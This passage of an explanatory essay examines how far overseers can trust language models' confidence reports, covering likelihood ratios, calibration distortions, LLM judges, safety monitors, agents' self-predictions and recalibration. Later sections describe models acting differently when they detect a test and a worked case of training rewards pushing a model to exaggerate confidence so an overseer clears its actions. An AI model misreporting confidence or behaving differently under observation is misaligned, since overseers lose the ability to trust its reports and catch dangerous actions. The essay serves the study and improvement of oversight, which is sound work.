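(r₁ − r₂)/β = log(q₁/q₂) − log(p₁/p₂)

An observer with access to both models can compute the right-hand side. If it equals 3, the rewards might differ by 0.6 with β = 0.2, or by 3 with β = 1. An observer without the reference model cannot compute it, and so cannot tell whether a high probability comes from the reward or from pretraining.

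Infinitely many reward functions can explain the same behaviour. *Learning from Failures* (2025) describes this general problem and tries to narrow the choice by focusing on pairs of answers that the inferred reward ranks wrongly or scores almost equally. Such pairs can rule out reward functions that fit all the easy comparisons, but they cannot determine the reward's scale, because doubling both the reward and β leaves every answer probability unchanged.

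## How far can an overseer rely on a language model's confidence?

An overseer is a person or automated system that decides what happens to a model's output. It can accept an answer, approve an action or send either to a human for review, and it may base that decision on a confidence report. The report can come from the model that produced the output or from a second model, such as a judge that grades answers or a monitor that looks for harmful content and actions.

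Language models already make such decisions routinely. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, asks users for permission before it runs commands, and users approve 93% of these requests, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. In auto mode, a classifier built on a language model approves or blocks the riskier actions instead of the user. In August 2026, Anthropic announced in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* that this mode would be the default on four subscription plans.

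### Confidence as a likelihood ratio

The strength of a piece of evidence is its likelihood ratio. For the safety of an action, this is how often the evidence appears when actions are safe, divided by how often it appears when they are unsafe. By Bayes' rule,

odds of safety after the evidence = odds of safety before it × likelihood ratio

The Claude Code classifier either clears or blocks an action, so its likelihood ratios can be calculated from its error rates. In Anthropic's tests, it blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions and missed 17% of 52 real actions in which the agent had gone beyond what the user wanted. A clearance has a likelihood ratio of 0.996/0.17, or about 5.9, in favour of safety. If one action in 1,000 is dangerous, a clearance raises the odds of safety from 999 to 1 to about 5,900 to 1. A block has a ratio of 0.83/0.004, or about 208, in favour of danger, but only about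 one blocked action in six would be dangerous because dangerous actions are so rare.

With only 52 cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be between 9% and 30%, so the ratio for a clearance could range from about 3 to 11.

For a graded report, an overseer needs r, the share of actions receiving that report that are safe, and the base rate b, the share of all actions that are safe.

likelihood ratio = [r/(1 − r)] / [b/(1 − b)]

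Suppose 95% of actions are safe, which is odds of 19 to 1. An accurate report of "90% safe" corresponds to odds of 9 to 1, so its likelihood ratio is 9/19, or about 0.47. The report is evidence of danger, even though it sounds reassuring, because it means the action is less likely to be safe than the average action.

An overseer can also use the ratio to adjust for a different base rate. If only half of the actions in a new setting are safe, the same report means odds of 0.47 to 1, a probability of 0.32. This assumes that the frequency of each report among safe actions and among unsafe actions has not changed.

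### One threshold under four error patterns

Suppose an overseer clears every action to which a model assigns at least a 90% probability of being safe. Of 1,000 actions, 500 have a true probability of safety of 0.99, 300 have 0.8, and 200 have 0.6. The table shows the results of this rule if the model outputs the true probabilities, stretches their log-odds as generalised cross-entropy (GCE) does, squeezes them as focal loss does, or outputs 1 for every true probability above one half.

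| Error pattern | What a report of 0.9 means | Actions cleared | Unsafe actions among them |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.90 | 500 | 5 |
| Stretch (GCE, κ = 0.7) | 0.66 | 800 | 65 |
| Squeeze (focal loss, γ = 2) | 0.997 | 0 | 0 |
| Collapse (every report is 1) | no such report | 1,000 | 145 |

With the stretch, actions with a true probability of 0.8 get reports of 0.99 and pass. With the squeeze, even actions with a true probability of 0.99 get reports of only 0.85, so the rule sends all 1,000 actions to a human. An overseer who knows the pattern can fix both problems by moving the threshold to the report that corresponds to a true probability of 0.9, which is 0.9993 under the stretch and 0.69 under the squeeze.

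The stretched threshold is impractical if the model states its confidence in whole percentages. A stated 99% would correspond to an undistorted confidence of 0.80, and the next value is 100%, so an overseer couldn't set a cut-off at 0.9.

No confidence threshold helps the overseer after a collapse, because the model reports the same confidence for all 1,000 actions. That report has a likelihood ratio of 1, so the overseer can rely only on the base rate.

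### Ranking and level

An overseer with time to review a tenth of all actions can choose the tenth with the lowest reported confidence, without relying on the exact values. This works equally well after a distortion that preserves the order of the reports. Afrin and Shihab (2026) prove in *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* that a strictly increasing map never changes the AUROC, which depends only on the ranking.

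A model's overall level of confidence can matter a lot even when its ranking of tasks by confidence stays the same. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) offered models nine programming contracts in a row. Each contract paid $1 for success and cost $1 for failure, and each model could solve about half of them. Every model overestimated its chances but made roughly rational decisions given those estimates. After some failures, Claude Sonnet 3.5 cut the share of contracts it accepted to about half and began to make a profit, although its AUROC did not improve. GPT-4.1 kept accepting too many, and its profit stayed near zero.

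A distortion that varies by topic also damages the ranking of answers by confidence. Suppose a model stretches its log-odds on coding questions and squeezes them on legal ones, with the same settings as in the table. It reports 0.99 for a coding answer with a true probability of 0.8, and 0.75 for a legal answer with a true probability of 0.95. A reviewer who starts with the lowest reports would check the legal answer first, even though the coding answer is more likely to be wrong. The order within each topic is still correct, so the reviewer would do better with a separate review quota for each topic.

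In the preregistered study *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, Michael, BenShushan and Bien (2026) found that models were most overconfident on hard tasks and underconfident on the easiest, so one correction may not suit every task. This doesn't prove that ranking answers by confidence has become less accurate, because a model whose reported confidence merely varies too little would show the same pattern.

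### Models as judges and monitors

Tian, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Overconfidence in LLM-as-a-Judge*, found that LLM judges report significantly more confidence than their accuracy justifies. Afrin and Shihab asked judges for the probability that an answer was correct, on eight kinds of task from arithmetic to code and summaries. Eight small judges, with 1 to 7 billion parameters, had an average Brier score of 0.414 (lower is better) and an AUROC of 0.61. A judge that always answered 0.5 would have had a Brier score of 0.25. Claude Sonnet 4.5, the only frontier model in the study, did slightly better than that, with 0.232.

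*Calibrating LLM Judges* (2025) points out that developers use LLM judges to supply training rewards and to rank models before release. A judge's confident mistakes can therefore affect later models as well as the answers it grades.

*Safety-Flag* (Hu, 2026) provides the most detailed comparison for monitors. Hu gave six general-purpose models about 1,400 items from seven safety benchmarks and had each model decide whether to flag each item as unsafe. Hu recorded the token probability of each decision and also asked the model for a confidence from 1 to 10. All six models were overconfident. The last two columns show the error rate on all items and on the half that remains after a human takes over those with the lowest token probabilities.

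| Model | ECE, token probability | ECE, stated confidence | Error rate, all items | Error rate, most confident half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.126 | 0.088 | 13.6% | 4.4% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.168 | 0.105 | 17.3% | 8.4% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 0.127 | 0.040 | 32.2% | 24.7% |

OLMo-2-7B has the lowest calibration error for stated confidence, yet human review helps it least because its mistakes are spread across high and low confidence. In all six models, stated confidence was better calibrated, while token probability was better at ranking errors. An overseer who sets a threshold might therefore prefer stated confidence, and one who fills a review quota might prefer token probability.

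Temperature scaling, fitted to half of the items, cut the expected calibration error of token probabilities on the other half by a factor of 2.8 to 6.0. Llama-3.1-8B needed the largest temperature, 9.0. That model flagged 85% of harmless items, and temperature scaling does not change any of those decisions.

Hu's benchmark was built so that about half its items are harmful, which matters when applying the results to a real platform. Suppose a recalibrated monitor assigns some items a 0.9 probability of harm, and 90% of those items on the benchmark are in fact harmful. The likelihood ratio is 9. On a platform where 1% of posts are harmful, the same score means odds of 9 to 99, or a probability of about 8%.

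The base rate can also change which monitor is best. OLMo-2-7B misses 54% of harmful items but flags only 10% of harmless ones. If 5% of posts are harmful and both errors are equally bad, it is the best of the six models because it has the lowest expected error rate. If a miss is ten times as bad as a false alarm, Qwen2.5-32B does better.

Hu also tested four dedicated guards, which are models trained only for moderation. They were better calibrated than the general models on average, but one missed 35% of harmful items and another missed 50%. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) found that some of the most accurate guards had some of the least reliable confidence. It counts how often a guard is wrong with more than 90% confidence. This count is more informative for a rule with a threshold of 0.9 than an average over the whole confidence range.

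### Agents that predict their own success

An agent working on a long task could in principle warn its user that it is about to fail. *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 100 difficult programming tasks. A fresh copy of the model that did the work estimated the chance of success, either from the task description and existing code or from the finished solution.

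| Model | Actual success | Predicted, finished solution | AUROC, before work began | AUROC, finished solution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Codex | 35% | 73% | 0.62 | 0.58 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 77% | 0.53 | 0.51 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 61% | 0.64 | 0.55 |

All three models were overconfident, and seeing the solution did not help them tell successes from failures. AUROC, which measures that ability, was slightly higher before the work began, but with 100 tasks none of these differences is statistically significant. Gemini's average prediction before the work was 99%, so nearly all its predictions were close to 100%.

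Recalibration can make confidence reports look much better than they are. For GPT-5.2 Codex, Platt scaling reduced the ECE to 0.01, but the AUROC was still 0.58. A constant confidence of 35% on every task would be just as well calibrated, but it wouldn't help the user decide which solution to trust.

Kaddour and colleagues also asked the reviewing model to look for bugs before it gave an estimate. This reduced Claude's ECE from 0.37 to 0.24 and raised its AUROC from 0.55 to 0.64. It lowered GPT-5.2 Codex's confidence about equally on good and bad solutions, so the ranking did not improve.

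Consulting several models adds less evidence when they make the same mistakes. If two checks fail independently, their likelihood ratios multiply, so two clearances from classifiers like Claude Code's would have a combined likelihood ratio of 5.9 × 5.9, or about 34. If both miss the same actions, the second clearance adds nothing. In estimates made before the work, the three models in the table agreed on whether the attempt would succeed for 87% of tasks, but they were right on only 13% of those tasks.

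It is unclear how a model's confidence changes during a task. Barkan and colleagues asked agents to estimate their chance of success after every step of 500 programming tasks, and all the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked. Kaddour and colleagues instead showed the partial work to a second copy of the model, whose confidence usually fell. For Claude Opus 4.5, the average estimate dropped from 58% a quarter of the way through to 17% at three quarters, which was below the true success rate. It fell about as much on successful attempts as on failed ones, so an overseer who stopped the agent whenever confidence dropped would have stopped both.

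Newer models are still overconfident. *Blind Spots* (2026) asked models to predict their success on command-line tasks before they started. On the easier of two benchmarks, the average predicted chance of success exceeded the actual success rate by 13 percentage points for GLM-5.2 and by 38 for the much smaller Qwen3.5-9B. On the harder one, the gaps were 15 and 41 points.

Training can improve these predictions. In *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, Hathidara (2026) rewarded a 7-billion-parameter agent for the accuracy of the confidence it stated at each step, using the task's final outcome as the label. In a simulated household, this reduced the ECE from 0.42 to below 0.12 without lowering the success rate. In a separate experiment on recorded attempts, the AUROC rose from about 0.5 to between 0.68 and 0.85 in three environments.

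Part of that AUROC comes from the agent's position in the task. A predictor using only the step number and output length had an AUROC of 0.79 to 0.86 and beat the trained confidence in two of the three environments. After Hathidara removed the effect of both, the trained confidence still had an AUROC of 0.63 to 0.81, while the untrained confidence was near chance.

The trained agent's confidence indicated from the first step which tasks it was likely to fail, but it was much less useful for distinguishing a good attempt from a bad one at the same task. It would therefore help more in deciding which tasks to delegate than in deciding whether to accept a particular result.

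Hathidara also compared reward formulas in one environment. The AUROC was 0.86 with a Brier reward and 0.84 with an absolute-error reward, which is not proper. An agent that exactly minimised absolute error would give only confidences of 0 or 1, so the agent trained with the absolute-error reward was probably still far from that optimum after 150 training steps.

### Recalibration when the task changes

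An overseer with labelled cases can fit a correction to the model's confidence and check whether it works. Berta and colleagues use this check to measure calibration error. They fit the correction on some of the cases and measure how much it lowers a suitable loss on the rest. On average, this reduction cannot exceed the true calibration error, so a clear reduction is good evidence that the model is miscalibrated.

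The harder problem is whether a correction fitted on one task works on another. Afrin and Shihab tested every ordered pair of their eight tasks with each of eight judges, 448 transfers in all. They compared the results with corrections fitted on just 16 labelled answers from the new task:

| Correction | Average change in Brier score | Transfers it made worse |
|---|---|---|
| Platt scaling, fitted on one other task | −0.052 | 34% |
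| Temperature, fitted on one other task | −0.147 | 13% |
| Temperature, fitted on all seven other tasks | −0.163 | 17% |
| Platt scaling, 16 answers from the new task | −0.136 | 12% |
| Temperature, 16 answers from the new task | −0.171 | 9% |

Temperature scaling may do better with so few cases because it fits only one parameter, while Platt scaling fits two. Even with the best correction, the average Brier score is about 0.24, barely below the 0.25 a judge would get by always writing 0.5. The correction removes most of the false confidence, but the corrected probabilities still carry little information about the right answer.

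Confidence corrections fitted on one task and applied to another did more harm to better judges. For four judges with 7 to 9 billion parameters, Platt scaling fitted on another task worsened the Brier score, where lower is better, in 55% of transfers. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, it raised the score by 0.052 on average, while Platt scaling fitted on 16 answers from the new task lowered it by 0.052. The Claude result is only suggestive because it comes from a single frontier model with 24 test answers per task.

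The change in accuracy between tasks only weakly predicts whether a confidence correction will fail to transfer. Afrin and Shihab found a correlation of 0.25 between this change and the harm from Platt scaling, which fell to 0.09 when another model wrote the answers. They also constructed two new tasks with identical accuracy on which the same correction has calibration errors of 0 and 0.5. The error is 0.5 on the second task because the model reports 0.25 confidence where its accuracy is 0.75, and vice versa.

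### Recalibration without labels

Afrin and Shihab prove that no method can guarantee calibration without labels or assumptions. Their proof uses two tasks whose questions and reports look exactly the same, but the answers are right 25% of the time in one and 75% in the other. Any method has to give the same corrected confidence in both tasks, so it must be wrong by at least 0.25 in one of them.

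Kong, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Calibration without Ground Truth*, avoid this result by assuming that a weaker model is calibrated and using it to correct a strong one. In their example, the strong model gives an event a probability of 10% in half of the cases and 70% in the other half, an average of 40%. The weak model always gives 50%. If the weak model is calibrated, the event happens half the time, so the strong model's probabilities must be too low on average.

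Their method makes the smallest change that removes the contradiction. For the Brier score, it raises both reports by ten percentage points, to 20% and 80%. This lowers the average expected score by 0.01 for any true probabilities that average 50%, but the score for one group can still get worse. If the event happens 10% of the time in the first group and 90% in the second, the correction worsens the first group's score and improves the second's.

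Kong and colleagues prove that a guaranteed improvement exists exactly when the two models' predictions contradict each other in this way, meaning that no pattern of outcomes would make both models calibrated. Many errors cause no such contradiction. For example, a strong model that assigns a probability of 5% in half of the cases and 95% in the other half also averages 50%, so it is consistent with the weak model even if the true probabilities are 30% and 70%. Without labels, an overseer would not notice that the strong model is overconfident.

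They tested the method on post-trained language models from three families, each with 8 billion parameters, and used the pretrained version of each as the reference. It cut the ECE by more than 40% on common multiple-choice benchmarks. Like DiCal, the method needs a well-calibrated pretrained model. Kong and colleagues extend the guarantee to an imperfect reference, but the guarantee weakens as the reference's calibration error grows.

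### From tests to ordinary use

All the corrections above assume that a model's reports mean the same thing in use as they did when they were measured. This assumption can fail if a model detects signs of a test, because it may then act more carefully, or express uncertainty more readily, than it would in ordinary work. More broadly, *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute, reports signs from pre-release tests that several of the properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening.

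A small change in behaviour can make a report much less useful. If a classifier misses 17% of dangerous actions in tests but 50% in use, the likelihood ratio of a clearance falls from 5.9 to 2. The studies of judges, monitors and agents described here used benchmarks or simulated tasks, so they cannot show whether confidence changes this way in use.

Rewards can also make a model's reported confidence less reliable once a decision depends on it. Suppose training uses the correctness reward with a Brier penalty, so the best report is the true probability η, but also gives a bonus of k whenever an overseer clears the action, which requires a report of at least 0.9. A model with η below 0.9 loses (0.9 − η)² in expected reward by reporting 0.9 instead of η, so exaggerating raises its expected reward whenever k is larger than that loss. With k = 0.04, every action with η between 0.7 and 0.9 gets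 a report of exactly 0.9. If the true probabilities are spread evenly over that range, these actions are correct only about 80% of the time. A calibration test on a version trained without the bonus would not reveal this exaggeration.

Anthropic's classifier avoids part of the problem because its input includes the user's messages and the agent's commands but not the agent's explanations, so those explanations cannot lead it to label a dangerous action as safe. When Anthropic added the agent's messages and the results of its commands to the input, the classifier did worse on the test set of overeager actions.

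### Why use confidence at all?

Human review is imperfect too. A user who approves 93% of requests is probably not examining each one closely, and nobody can check every answer. Confidence with a likelihood ratio of 3 is weak evidence, but it takes almost no effort to obtain and helps an overseer decide which answers to check. In Hu's comparison, reviewing the least confident half of the items reduced the error rate on the rest for all six models.

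The best models also state confidence about as well as a person does. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) gave 15 frontier models 200 unpublished multiple-choice questions. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had Brier scores of 0.103, and a human volunteer with internet access and a minute per question scored 0.105. Five models scored worse than 0.1875, the score for guessing at random and always stating 25% confidence.

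A Brier score rewards accuracy as well as good confidence, so the tie overstates how good the models' confidence is relative to the volunteer's. Gemini was right on 82.7% of the questions and would have scored 0.143 if it had stated 82.7% every time. Varying its confidence improved this to 0.103. The volunteer was right on 70.5% and would have scored 0.208 by stating 70.5% every time, and so gained far more from knowing which answers to doubt.

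An overseer can limit the damage from a bad report by checking a random sample of the actions that the rule clears. If a sample of 300 includes no unsafe actions, the overseer can be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of all cleared actions are unsafe. The sample comes from ordinary use, so this check works even if the model behaves differently in tests, but the reviewer must be able to recognise an unsafe action.

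### What a developer would need to disclose

Knowing the training objective is not enough to interpret a report, because trained networks often depart from the predicted distortion. An outsider would need measurements as well:

- **Source of the number.** The developer should say whether it is a token probability, a share of repeated answers or a stated confidence, and give the prompt, the sampling settings and any later correction. Access matters too. Hu could not report a token-based ECE for GPT-5.4 mini because its API hides the option probabilities.
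- **Training incentives.** These include the loss or reward that shaped the number, its settings, any rescaling of rewards, and any bonus for sounding sure or getting an action cleared.
- **Error pattern by task.** For each task, an overseer needs the observed accuracy at each level of confidence, with the number of cases and the errors above common thresholds. One ECE for all tasks can hide opposite errors.
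- **Base rate of the test cases.** Without it, nobody can turn a calibration curve into a likelihood ratio for a setting with a different base rate.
- **Ranking within and between tasks.** A high overall AUROC may show only that the model can tell easy tasks from hard ones.
- **Behaviour outside tests.** The developer should compare confidence in evaluations with confidence in ordinary use, and report how often the model suspects a test.
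- **Model version.** Further training can change the distortion, so each update needs new measurements.
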